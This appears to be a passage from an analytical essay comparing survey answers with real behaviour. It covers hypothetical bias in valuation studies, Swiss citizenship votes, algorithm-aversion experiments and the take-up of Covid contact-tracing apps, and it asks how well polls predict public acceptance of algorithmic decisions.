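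The dispute extends to conjoint experiments, the method Horvath and colleagues used on visas and parking permits. Penn and Hu found that choice experiments reduce the bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer a price from people's choices among products, overstate it more than asking for a price directly does. In *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, Little, Broadbent and Berrens found no sign that choice experiments do better than other formats. They counted how often researchers reported a significant gap between hypothetical and real answers, and found one in about 60% of 225 comparisons. This measure is rough because a small study can miss a large gap.

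All of this concerns what people would pay, whereas Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, examined how much money people would want in return for something. Most of the studies they reviewed showed no hypothetical bias or less than usual, and in their own field experiment with containers of honey, hypothetical and real answers did not differ significantly. This may be the closer comparison for some algorithmic decisions, since residents don't buy an automated permit office but might accept one in return for a lower fee or a quicker answer.

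### Warnings and follow-up questions

In the simplest remedy, called "cheap talk", researchers tell respondents before the question that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and urge them to answer as if the money were real. In another, researchers ask respondents afterward how sure they are and change unsure "yes" answers to "no".

In an invented example of the certainty adjustment, 60 of 100 people say they would pay $20 for the reserve pass, and the survey asks those 60 to rate their certainty from 1 to 10. If 35 of them answer 8 or more, a cutoff of 8 gives 35% support. A cutoff of 6 might give 48% from the same answers. Researchers often choose the cutoff after seeing which one reproduces the real payments, but someone forecasting a new decision has no real payments to check against. Little and colleagues call both remedies "largely ad hoc".

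Even so, the remedies narrow the gap. Murphy and colleagues compared treated and untreated answers within nine studies, and the median ratio of hypothetical to real values fell from 2.66 to 1.18. Atozou and colleagues' model implies that cheap talk cuts the ratio by about a quarter and a certainty adjustment by nearly half. Applied to the 1.58 median for untreated surveys, cheap talk would lower the ratio to about 1.2, and the certainty adjustment would overcorrect, lowering it to about 0.8. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that cheap talk works better where the actual gap is larger. They suggest some studies concluded it was useless because there was little bias to remove.

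### When respondents think the answer counts

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves object to comparing "hypothetical" with "real" answers. Poe and Vossler (2012) explain in *Consequentiality and contingent values* that Carson and Groves instead divide survey questions by whether the respondent has anything at stake. A question is consequential if the respondent thinks the answers might influence what an agency does and cares about the outcome. Otherwise every answer leaves the respondent equally well off, and economic theory doesn't predict which one she will give.

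People may not answer truthfully even when their answers have consequences. Suppose a company asks whether people would buy a new gadget for $50. Someone who is mildly interested should say yes, because that makes the gadget more likely to reach the shops, and she can decide then whether to buy it. The same goes for a survey about a possible charity appeal. A vote on a single project is different if everyone must pay once it passes, because a yes vote makes both the project and the payment more likely. Carson and his co-authors argue that people do best to vote truthfully in such a referendum, provided that it binds everyone and doesn't affect what else the authorities might offer. They argue that this holds even for an advisory vote, as long as more yes votes make the project more likely.

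In Little and colleagues' data, researchers reported a significant gap between hypothetical answers and real choices in 29 of 45 comparisons that used yes/no questions about private goods, but in only 13 of 31 that used referendum questions about public goods.

At a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona, groups of visitors voted on whether to fund a metal box called Mr. Twister. If a majority agreed, everyone in the group paid a fixed sum and got a ticket stub from a famous game. Other groups knew that a coin flip would decide whether a yes result took effect, and still others knew that no money would change hands. The table gives the percentage who voted yes.

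| Experiment | Real vote | 50% chance of taking effect | Hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and List, $5 | 33 | 32 | 84 |
| Landry and List, $10 | 19 | 20 | 75 |
| Carson and colleagues, $10 | 46 | 48 | 60 |

Halving the chance that the vote would count made almost no difference. In Carson and colleagues' version, even a 20% chance produced 44% yes, close to the real vote. The yes votes jumped only when the chance fell to zero. The groups were small, between 46 and 96 people, but the pattern appears in all three rows. Vossler and Evans had students vote on paying for a recycling container on campus. Students told that the organisers would treat their votes as advice behaved like those in a binding vote, while those in a hypothetical vote were willing to pay roughly twice as much.

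A vaguer question can make answers less truthful. In a laboratory study, *Experimental evidence on deliberate misrepresentation in referendum contingent evaluation* (2003), only half of participants voted truthfully in an advisory vote when they didn't know what the project would cost or how the votes would decide the outcome. By contrast, in four experiments that Poe and Vossler pooled, where participants knew the cost and their own payoff, 92% of votes matched the voter's interest. Poe and Vossler also point out that respondents who don't believe the stated cost may answer truthfully about a different proposal from the one the researcher intended.

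Conjoint experiments raise a further difficulty because they ask for many choices in a row, and respondents can't tell which, if any, might matter. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) identified conditions under which people still have a reason to answer a series of yes/no choices truthfully, and tested those conditions in a field experiment with stakes ranging from binding payments to none.

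### Surveys checked against referendums

Voting on a local project is more like approving a public system than buying something is, and a few researchers have surveyed people about a project that later went to a real vote.

*Is hypothetical bias universal* (Johnston, 2006) compares a survey about a proposed public water supply in the village of North Scituate, Rhode Island, with the binding referendum that followed. The village wanted to gauge support before paying for the referendum. At the eventual cost of $250 a quarter per household, 48.4% of survey respondents and 45.7% of voters said yes. The survey went out before a referendum was scheduled, so respondents had not heard a campaign. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.69), but that p-value implies a standard error of roughly 7 points, so the survey could still have overstated support by 10 points. The result is good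 evidence that the bias was much smaller than in Tucson, where 84% said yes but only 33% followed through.

Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003), in *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, ran an earlier test in Corvallis, Oregon, on a property tax to improve the riverfront. They asked people how they would vote in the upcoming referendum and kept only the answers of those who, according to the records, went on to vote. This removes one familiar source of error, since nonvoters also answer surveys. But it is an easier test than Johnston's, because respondents already had a real vote coming.

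Vossler and Watson tested the effect of believing that a survey matters in *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*. They studied Middleborough, Massachusetts, which voted in November 2010 on a property tax for open space, recreation and water protection. Supporters had kept the proposal quiet to avoid stirring up opposition, and only 6% of the people surveyed before the newspapers covered it knew a vote was coming. The survey asked people how they would vote and, separately, how far they thought officials would take its results into account.

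The survey put the yes vote at 50.7%, but 53.5% voted yes in the referendum, so the bias here was towards no. Among the 19% of respondents who thought officials would ignore the survey, 25.6% said yes, compared with 57.4% of everyone else. *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality* (2013) concludes that the survey underestimated support at the precinct level and that this gap disappears among respondents who thought their answers counted.

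Dropping the doubters cut the average error across the six precincts from about 6 points to 4, but it turned a townwide estimate that was 3 points too low into one that was 4 points too high. It also left a fifth of the electorate out of the forecast. The survey can't show whether doubt made people say no, because opponents of a tax may be more likely to believe that officials don't listen.

Some economists doubt that hypothetical votes can match real ones. A team led by Ronald Cummings found that they differed in an experiment. Other economists replied that the difference disappeared with better statistical analysis, and *Should We Trust Hypothetical Referenda* defends the original finding. In Carson and Groves' view, both sides could be right, because Cummings' participants knew that their hypothetical votes would change nothing, while the residents of North Scituate had reason to think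 theirs might.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether to give individual immigrants citizenship. Voters received a leaflet that described each applicant's sex, age, country of origin, education, language skills, years in Switzerland and degree of integration. These votes were in effect a vignette experiment with real consequences, and Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) repeated it as a survey in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, showed them invented applicants described by the same features, and compared the answers of those who said they had voted in the old referendums with the actual results.

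Each respondent saw one of five designs, assigned at random. Some read a paragraph about one applicant at a time, much like the leaflet. Others saw two applicants side by side in a table. Some of these respondents had to choose one, while the rest could accept or reject each.

In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The side-by-side table without a forced choice reproduced this gap almost exactly. Across 21 effects of applicants' features, its estimates differed from those in the real votes by 2 percentage points on average and 9 at most. The single-paragraph vignette looked most like the leaflet but did much worse, and its estimates for origin were indistinguishable from zero.

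Hainmueller and colleagues think the side-by-side table made people pay more attention. With single vignettes, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% for the paired table, and the answers of someone who accepts everybody can't show which features matter. The survey impressively detected discrimination that people had a motive to conceal, more than ten years after the votes. But the 2-point average makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because most features had almost no effect in the real votes, and a survey scores well on those features if it also finds no effect.

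However, the paired table overestimated support. It predicted that voters would reject about 21% of the actual applicants, but they had rejected 37%. No other design without a forced choice came closer. The forced-choice design did, but only because it fixes the rejection rate at 50% whatever people think.

Accuracy also depended on who answered. When the team gave the forced-choice version to students and staff at a university in Zurich, the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants disappeared, and the worst estimate was 28 points off. The same design had been off by 4 points on average with voters from the relevant municipalities.

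### What carries over to approval of an algorithm

None of the price ratios can correct an opinion poll. A ratio such as 1.35 compares sums of money, and its effect on a percentage depends on how people's valuations are distributed. If a poll finds that 70% of residents approve of automated parking permits, an official cannot divide by 1.35 to forecast 52%.

When people overstate what they would pay by the same ratio, the error in the percentage who say yes can still vary widely. In two invented towns, everyone overstates the value of a service by a factor of 1.35, and a survey asks whether they would pay $20 for it. In the first town the service is worth $18 to each person, so they all state $24.30 and say yes, but nobody pays. In the second it is worth $30 to each person, so everyone says yes and everyone pays. The survey overstates support by 100 percentage points in the first town and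 is accurate in the second. Murphy and colleagues left 13 studies out of their dataset because these reported only the percentages who said yes, and they explain that ratios of percentages and ratios of prices have different meanings.

A ratio taken from percentages is no better as a correction. Hypothetical support in Tucson was 2.5 times real support at $5 and 3.9 times at $10, but 1.3 times in Carson and colleagues' version. It also isn't clear which percentage to divide. If 70% approve, dividing that by 1.35 lowers approval to 52%, but dividing the 30% who don't approve by 1.35 raises it to 78%.

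For algorithms, even the direction of the error is uncertain. In a price survey, people say yes too often because they don't have to pay. In a survey about an algorithm, people can approve or object without living with the result. A man who says a human should decide his benefit claim doesn't have to wait three more weeks for the decision, and a woman who approves of fraud-detection software doesn't have to answer its letters. I expect people to overstate their liking for an option when the question leaves out its drawbacks, so a survey would find too much support for human review if it doesn't mention delay, and too much support for automation if it doesn't mention mistakes. This also rules out a simple cheap-talk script. Researchers can truthfully tell people that respondents overstate what they'd pay, but a warning about algorithms would have to say which way respondents err, and we can't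 learn that from the price studies.

The conditions that widen the gap between hypothetical and real choices may carry over to AI decisions, and one of them is unfamiliarity. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that adding familiarity and contextual cues substantially improved models of the bias. Few people have had to choose between a human and an algorithm to assess a claim, and most respondents to one British survey didn't know that the government uses AI for welfare benefits.

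Hypothetical answers may also miss real choices because respondents doubt that their answers matter. When researchers surveyed Iowans about a local lake, fewer than 7% thought the results would have no effect on policy. Poe and Vossler expect many more doubters when a survey looks purely academic, as most conjoint experiments on algorithms do. A survey designer could identify the doubters with one extra question, as in Middleborough. If they answered very differently from everyone else, that would be a reason to distrust the headline figure.

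Surveys should overstate the take-up of optional AI systems by more than they overstate votes for compulsory ones, because people can decide later whether to use an optional system. A resident who is asked whether the council should offer an optional AI adviser can say yes now and never use it, like the gadget buyer. A resident who is asked whether to automate all parking permits, at a stated saving per household, is closer to the voters of North Scituate. A question about a compulsory system will also predict votes better if it includes the cost, as the water survey did, than if it only asks "Do you support the use of AI in public services?"

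The Swiss results support trusting surveys more on the relative importance of features than on the level of approval. They also give a rough idea of how large an effect must be to be credible. The forced-choice design was off by 4 points on average in Switzerland, and giving humans the largest share in a decision added only 1 to 4 points in Horvath and colleagues' forced-choice experiment, so that effect could be an artefact of the method. The 11 to 18 points for higher accuracy are much less likely to be an artefact, although the forced-choice design did miss one Swiss effect by 21 points.

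The Swiss voters were deciding about other people, as most respondents do when they judge a system for screening visa applicants or benefit claimants. The comparison therefore validates surveys as a guide to how citizens vote on other people's cases. The decision subjects were the people applying for citizenship, and the researchers had no data on how those who were refused reacted.

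## Test the answers against experiments in which an algorithm really decides

Researchers can study decision subjects more directly than the Swiss comparison allowed. They hire people for a small job, tell some that an algorithm will decide part of their pay and others that a human will, and watch what both groups do. The sums are small, but participants gain or lose real money.

Much of this research concerns algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human decision-maker or adviser to an algorithm that is at least as good. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term in 2015 with an article on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Surveys often find this aversion, and the experiments test whether it lasts once people see an algorithm's decision.

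### Why surveys and workplaces disagree about AI managers

*Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) compares two kinds of evidence on AI managers, meaning software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work. In vignette studies, people imagine working under such a manager. In case studies, researchers survey, interview or observe people who already do. People who read vignettes expect to lose autonomy and motivation, and doubt that an AI could evaluate them properly. Workers in case studies often trust the system's procedures, and some feel empowered by it.

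Vignettes may overstate dislike because people predict their own feelings badly. They underestimate how well they will adapt and overestimate how strong and lasting their feelings will be. Few of them have had an AI manager, so they rely on news coverage, which is mostly negative. They may also find it hard to say how they would feel after six months under an AI manager and instead report how they feel about switching to one today, which favours whatever they are used to.

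Case studies may err in the other direction and overstate acceptance. Companies introduce AI managers first in the jobs best suited to AI management, and workers who hate the system may leave. Suppose 100 couriers start work under a scheduling app, 40 quit because of it, and 45 of the remaining 60 like it. A survey of current staff would find 75% approval, but only 45% of everyone who tried the app like it. Workers who fear for their jobs may also praise the system in case their employer reads the answers. Researchers also seldom have a comparable group under human managers.

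The missing comparison group can't explain everything, though. Dong and colleagues cite five studies as evidence that workers can be more productive under AI, and three have "field experiment" in their titles. The two methods also tend to cover different jobs, because companies have mostly automated the management of low-skilled work. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from real differences between jobs, not from an error in either method.

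### A bonus that depends on the verdict

Dong and colleagues ran a survey and an experiment. In the survey of 488 people in the UK, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI managers, while 34.5% disapproved of AI assistants and 29.6% of AI co-workers. Opposition rose to 73% for managerial work that involves understanding people's feelings. Respondents who feared losing their autonomy or having no channel to appeal tended to be less accepting of AI managers (correlations of −0.46 and −0.43). Belief in the AI's competence was only weakly correlated with acceptance (0.15).

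The experiment used 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do short tasks for pay. Each took a 100-question personality test that lasted about 15 minutes. They knew that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken it seriously, and that a bonus depended on that judgment. Dong and colleagues chose this kind of judgment because people think it takes psychological insight and doubt that an AI has any.

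The workers came back the next day to learn the verdict and whether they would get the $1.30. Both kinds of manager applied the same rules, such as flagging people who gave nearly the same answer to everything. The researchers then reversed half of the verdicts at random, so some careful workers read that they had been careless and would get nothing. Afterwards the researchers told everyone the truth and paid the careful workers.

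| Outcome | Algorithm as manager | Human as manager |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test seriously | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Own rating of seriousness, out of 7 | 6.37 | 6.36 |
| Came back on the second day | 73.7% | 70.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, nor are the differences in motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to do a similar job again. The verdict, however, mattered a great deal. Careful workers who lost the bonus thought they had been treated unfairly, whichever manager had judged them.

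A sample this size could easily have missed a modest difference. With 266 workers under the algorithm and 238 under the human, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.25 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results on reactions to AI and found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment had about a 65% chance of detecting a gap that size on the first day and about a 50% chance on the second, when only 363 workers returned.

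The chance of detecting a difference was lower still among workers wrongly judged careless. About 220 of the 363 had taken the test seriously, and roughly 110 of those were wrongly judged careless, or about 55 per manager. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only a gap of half a standard deviation or more. Among workers who really had been careless, the effect of the manager's identity on perceived fairness fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

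The result is firmer for some outcomes than for others. The two groups' ratings of their own seriousness differ by 0.01 of a point, with a margin of error from about 0.13 lower to 0.15 higher under the algorithm. An aversion of 0.21 standard deviations would have lowered the rating by about 0.17, so an average-sized effect on that measure is unlikely. But the margin of error for the share who took the test seriously still includes a drop of 9 percentage points under the algorithm.

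Dong and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well "no difference" and "some difference" predict the data. The data were at least 14 times as likely under "no difference". But this ratio depends on how large a difference the rival hypothesis predicts, and a hypothesis that predicts large differences does badly when the true one is small. The Bayes factors are therefore good evidence against a large difference but weaker evidence against a small one.

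The survey and the experiment measured different things, so both results can be right. British adults in the survey gave their views on replacing managers in general, while online workers in the experiment had a boss for one 15-minute task. Someone could object to spending years working for an AI but accept a single AI decision worth $1.30. Dong and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to dispatch centres, ride-sharing drivers or offices. They also point to job interviews, where people in one study expected AI interviews to be less fair than human ones, and people in another rated the two about equally fair after a simulated interview.

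### Hired by an algorithm, asked about government

In February 2023, another team ran a larger experiment on the same marketplace. They first asked American workers whether governments should use predictive algorithms instead of humans for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. Most respondents opposed the idea, especially for punishments.

The researchers then invited 2,375 workers to a second job. One version paid $3 and supposedly suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture, and the other paid $1. Three days later, workers learned which version they had been given and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had made the choice. In fact, the researchers had assigned the versions at random and everyone did the same work, but the difference in pay was real.

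The third part of the experiment was the work itself, which was to read eight expert comments and rate their tone. Each worker's comments were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers about government algorithms again, and 1,502 of them answered.

Workers who thought an algorithm had placed them were less satisfied with the placement and put less effort into the task. They also made slightly more mistakes, though this result passes only the loosest significance threshold. Dong and colleagues found no such effect on effort. The second experiment may have found one because its sample was larger, with about 750 workers per group, enough to detect a gap of 0.14 standard deviations. Timing may also explain the difference, because the algorithm in the second experiment had decided something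 about the workers before they started.

Workers could comment on the decision, and 36% did. About three-quarters of those comments came from workers turned down for the better job, and 44% of the workers placed by an algorithm blamed or mentioned it when they objected. One wrote that an algorithm couldn't know them personally. But workers turned down by a human made the same complaint, with one writing "Daniel is clueless about me". Much of the anger was probably about losing $2, though the objections to the algorithm would look like algorithm aversion if read alone.

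Having an algorithm for a boss did not change what workers thought of government algorithms, whether it had given them the good job or the bad one. This null result is more informative than the one in Dong and colleagues' experiment. The largest estimated effect was 0.010 on the researchers' scale, with a margin of error that reaches about 0.025. Reading favourable comments about AI moved views by 0.043 to 0.045 on the same scale, so the experiment could have detected an effect of that size.

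The comments still had an effect several days later. Workers who read the favourable ones were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read the critical ones were 8 points less likely. Even workers who were sceptical at first became more favourable after reading good news about AI. Views on parole and restraining orders hardly changed.

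These results are a problem for anyone who surveys the public before and after introducing a system. The second survey could show steady support even though the people subject to the system have begun to put in less effort. It could also show a swing caused more by a week of news coverage than by the system. On the other hand, workers may have seen no connection between a hiring algorithm and parole. The researchers suggest studying people whom an algorithm has approved or refused for a visa, permit or benefit, because their experience is closer to the policy question.

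### Choosing who divides the money

Neither experiment let workers choose their manager, which is normal in paid work but leaves their preferences unknown. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) gave people the choice. Their participants, nearly all students recruited in Hamburg, earned tokens through three tasks meant to represent luck, effort and talent: winning a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. Chugunova and Luhan then paired the participants, and each person chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random.

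The human decision-maker was another participant, who had nothing to gain and was told only to "make a fair decision". The algorithm drew on a survey in which 506 people said how they would divide the tokens. For example, where one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed left the tokens alone and 22% split them, so the algorithm chose those options with the same probabilities.

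The 192 participants made six choices each, and 64% of those choices went to the algorithm. The share barely changed when the human decision-maker might have favoured one of the pair for sharing a taste in paintings, so fear of bias doesn't seem to explain this preference. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to prefer the human, because participants in earlier studies disliked leaving moral decisions to machines.

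How the two deciders were described may partly explain the surprising result. The algorithm offered the pooled judgement of several hundred people, and the alternative was one stranger, so someone could choose the algorithm for that reason without liking algorithms. Chugunova and Luhan found no link between participants' attitudes to risk and their choices, which counts somewhat against the idea that they were avoiding one person's whims.

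Participants saw the decisions only after they had made all six choices. On seven-point scales, they rated a human's decision about a quarter of a point higher for both satisfaction and fairness than an algorithm's decision with a similar result. Although the choice of decider was real and money was at stake, people who got the kind of decider they had picked were no more satisfied with the outcome than people who didn't.

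Fairness ratings depended more on the decision itself than on whether a human or an algorithm made it. Losing tokens lowered the rating by 0.9 points. Decisions that followed no recognisable principle lowered it by 1.4, about six times the drop when an algorithm decided. One such decision would let one person keep the winnings from the coin toss but split what the other had earned by counting. The algorithm treated each kind of token separately, so 13% of its decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions.

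Judging by Chugunova and Luhan's figures, a more consistent algorithm would close only part of the gap in satisfaction, though they expect it would probably close all of it. The algorithm made 10 more inconsistent decisions per 100, at 1.4 points each, which adds about 0.14 to the average fairness gap. The quarter of a point remains after their statistical model accounts for inconsistent decisions, so removing those decisions would not eliminate it.

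They also report that people reacted no more harshly to an algorithm's inconsistent decisions than to a human's, unlike in Dietvorst and colleagues' work. That comparison uses very little data, because the humans made only a dozen or so inconsistent decisions.

### What hundreds of experiments add up to

Reviewers combine experiments like these by converting each result into Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

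*d* = (average response to AI − average response to a human) ÷ standard deviation

A negative *d* means that people respond worse to the AI than to the human. If people give a human decision-maker an average rating of 5.0 on a seven-point scale and an AI 4.7, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is −0.3 ÷ 1.5 = −0.2. If *d* is −0.21 and you pick at random one person who rated the AI and one who rated the human, the human decision-maker will have the higher rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no aversion.

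| Review | Results pooled | Participants | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |

A third review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin and colleagues, pooled 442 results from 82,078 people and sorted them by type of task. People preferred the AI (*d* = 0.27) for tasks where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, gives forecasting a product's sales as an example. For all other tasks, people preferred humans (*d* = −0.50).

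Few decisions about people are likely to meet both conditions, since a claimant or defendant usually wants someone to consider the details of their case. Zehnle and colleagues' results by area are consistent with this. The average is −0.45 for legal matters and public safety and −0.40 for social welfare, but only −0.12 for operations and management. The first two averages come from only 28 and 15 results.

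Under Zehnle and colleagues' model, a new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −1.20 (strong aversion) to 0.78 (strong liking). Many of the results don't fit the strict definition of algorithm aversion, because most studies never told participants how well the AI performed. The average effect was −0.23 where the AI and the human performed equally well and −0.53 where the AI was worse, but preferring a human to a worse AI is reasonable.

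Aversion has also faded. Studies from 2015 to 2019 average −0.42, and those from 2020 onwards average −0.12. The latest study dates from 2023, so none covers people who have spent years using capable chatbots. An official who relies on a 2018 survey probably overestimates current aversion.

### Whether behaviour is kinder to AI than attitudes

Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. If that is right, vignettes overstate aversion, as Dong and colleagues suspect. But Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI is stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, which seems to mean that stated attitudes overstate appreciation instead.

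Comparing designs feature by feature gives little support for the first claim. Aversion was smaller where researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23) and where participants had real incentives (−0.16 against −0.22). It was slightly larger in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21) and where participants saw something richer than text (−0.26 against −0.20). Each of these differences could be due to chance. A measure that combined several features might show a clearer trend, but only 21 of the 440 results come from the field.

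Li and colleagues had even fewer real-world results, 7 out of 287. They estimate almost no difference between real and hypothetical settings, but the margin of error runs from about −0.4 to 0.3, so there could be a sizeable difference in either direction. Their simple averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17) hardly differ, but behaviour came out 0.27 lower than attitudes after they adjusted for other features of the studies.

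Incentives may explain why the adjustment matters. People who could earn more by performing well were more willing to accept AI, by 0.36. If studies that measure behaviour also pay for performance more often, the payments would hide a reluctance that appears only after the adjustment. Even then, the comparison isn't a clean test of stated preferences against actions, because Li and colleagues count intentions as behaviour.

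The findings of Zehnle and Qin don't have to conflict. Realism and behaviour are separate, since a laboratory study can record a choice and a field study can use a questionnaire. Both findings would also follow if attitude questions exaggerated both liking and disliking. Suppose, with invented figures, that people like AI for one task in four. Attitude questions give a *d* of 0.40 for that task and −0.60 for each of the others, while behaviour gives 0.20 and −0.40. Appreciation is weaker in behaviour, as Qin and colleagues found. The average across all four tasks is −0.35 for attitudes and −0.25 for behaviour, so overall aversion is weaker too, as Zehnle and colleagues found.

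If that explanation holds, an official should expect real reactions, both favourable and unfavourable, to be milder than survey answers. If behaviour is less favourable than attitudes for every kind of task, as Li and colleagues' adjusted figure suggests, surveys understate resistance. The reviews don't show which is right, because they compare different studies of different tasks.

The reviews also mix customers with people whom an algorithm makes decisions about. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists studies of restaurant robots, machine-written news, investment advice and self-driving cars, alongside a few on hiring and policing. A diner who can order from a waiter instead is in a very different position from a driver fined by a computer.

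### The comparison that public services need

A direct test would ask one group to imagine a decision and give another group the same decision for real. None of the experiments above does this for a public body such as a police force or a benefits office. The studies of job interviews come closest, but they involved different participants and researchers.

A city could run such a test on parking fines. If a computer and an officer both review the camera footage, the city could randomly choose which one each letter mentions and count how many drivers contest each version. A survey would show the two letters to other drivers and ask whether they would contest the fine. The city could then compare the predicted effect of mentioning the computer with the actual effect.

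The sample would have to be large. If 10% of drivers contest a fine from an officer and 12% contest one from a computer, the city needs about 3,800 letters of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A big city already issues that many fines, so the main cost would be the survey.

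## Test the answers against take-up where people are free to refuse

In 2020, anyone with a smartphone could refuse a Covid-19 contact-tracing app, whereas drivers can't refuse a fine on the grounds that a computer issued it. The apps used a simple rule to decide whom to ask to stay at home. Each phone recorded which others came close for long enough, typically 15 minutes, and if its owner reported a positive test, the owners of those phones got a warning. Researchers surveyed people about such apps before most countries had one, and health authorities later counted the downloads, so we can compare the share of people who said they would install an app with the share who downloaded one.

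### What people said about contact-tracing apps

Altmann, Milsom and colleagues surveyed 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US between 20 March and 10 April 2020 for *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (2020). Almost 75% said they would probably or definitely install an app, and at least 68% in every country said they would install or keep one. These answers looked encouraging because a simulation had suggested that an app could stop the epidemic if about 60% of the population used it.

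Far fewer people installed the apps. In *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future*, Naous, Bonner and colleagues (2022) give user numbers for each national app. By September 2020, Germany's app had 17.8 million users, or 21% of inhabitants, and France's had 2.3 million, or 3%. Italy's had 4 million, or about 7% of Italians, although the paper gives 14%. Britain's app launched that month and reached 40% a year later. The United States never had a national app.

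France and Germany did better in 2021, reaching 47% and 39% by September, but by then both apps could also store a Covid certificate. Installing an app to carry proof of vaccination is weak evidence of being willing to have one's contacts traced.

Children and very old people explain only part of the gap. Germans aged 18 to 77 make up about three-quarters of the population, so even if nobody else had the app, at most 29% of them had it in September 2020. The survey also didn't predict which countries would have the highest take-up. French and Italian respondents were keener than Germans, but by that September Germany's take-up was three times Italy's and seven times France's. The quality of each app and its launch probably mattered more than the differences in attitude that the survey measured.

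Blom, Wenz and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* that Altmann and colleagues overestimated support because they recruited online, where people interested in technology are overrepresented. That can't be the whole explanation, because Altmann and colleagues got almost the same result when they repeated the German survey with a panel recruited at random offline.

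Another filter, a comprehension check, may have mattered more. Only 6,166 of the 10,308 people who agreed to take part passed it and went on to the main questions. In the German repeat, people who failed the check were less willing to install the app. But even if everyone screened out had refused, about 45% of the 10,308 would still have been willing.

The description of the app was also favourable. British respondents read that it would help keep their loved ones safe and "might even stop" the epidemic, but read nothing about false alarms or flat batteries. In a French survey of 1,003 people, *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing*, only 19% supported an app and half were reluctant. That was much closer to actual take-up, though still well above 3%.

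Opinion also changed after the spring of 2020. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies*, surveyed four separate samples of Germans. In late March 2020, 68% found government access to medical records acceptable in the emergency, but by November only 35% did, even though infections were rising again. In the spring, between 55% and 64% found various hypothetical tracking schemes acceptable. Later, 36% and then 41% said they had downloaded the real app.

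### Asking the same people twice

Blom and colleagues predicted take-up much more closely, for two reasons. They asked during the week of the German launch, when the app's design was public, and they counted people as potential users only if they were willing, had a suitable phone, and could install the app or knew someone who would help. Of 3,276 adults aged 18 to 77, 81% had the phone and could install the app or get help, and 38% were also willing. By 10 July, less than a month later, 36% of the same panel said they had installed it.

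The match is less exact for individuals. Among the 2,877 people who answered both times, the correlation between intention and installation was 0.6. If both answers were yes or no, that implies that of every 100 people, roughly 28 said yes and installed the app, 10 said yes and didn't, and 8 said no but did. The last two groups nearly cancel out, so the survey would have predicted the total well. But someone using it to find the people who needed a reminder would have missed many of them.

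Take-up was also higher in the panel than in Germany as a whole. Panel members reported 36% in July, but downloads could account for at most 29% of that age group even in September. The forecast was therefore accurate for the panel but at least 7 points too high for the country. Blom and colleagues warn that their panel may overrepresent people interested in technology.

Stated intention also predicted use in the Netherlands. In *The Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App*, Hengst, Lechner and colleagues (2023) followed a Dutch panel from shortly after the app's launch in October 2020 until December. Each extra point of intention on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of using the app in December by 1.77, after accounting for existing use. But only 28% adopted the app nationwide. Intentions can predict who is more likely to act even when they are poor predictors of how many people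 will.

### Where the missing users went

In Australia, a smaller share of people downloaded the government's COVIDSafe app than had said they would. Garrett, White and colleagues (2021), in *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*, surveyed different samples before and after the app's release in April 2020 and found a "large intention-behaviour gap". In an article on the same research, *70% of people surveyed said they'd download a coronavirus app*, Dennis, Perfors and colleagues (2020) report that 44% had downloaded it by 7 May. The prime minister had repeatedly linked the lifting of restrictions to the number of downloads, so people had more reason to install it than an ordinary app.

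Another 17% said they still planned to download it. Among people who hadn't downloaded it, 22% were weighing the pros and cons, 19% hadn't had time and 12% had technical problems. Privacy was the main concern among those who said they wouldn't download it, but only 31% of them named it. The 44% was probably too high for the country as a whole, because the app had about 7 million users in September, or 28% of the population.

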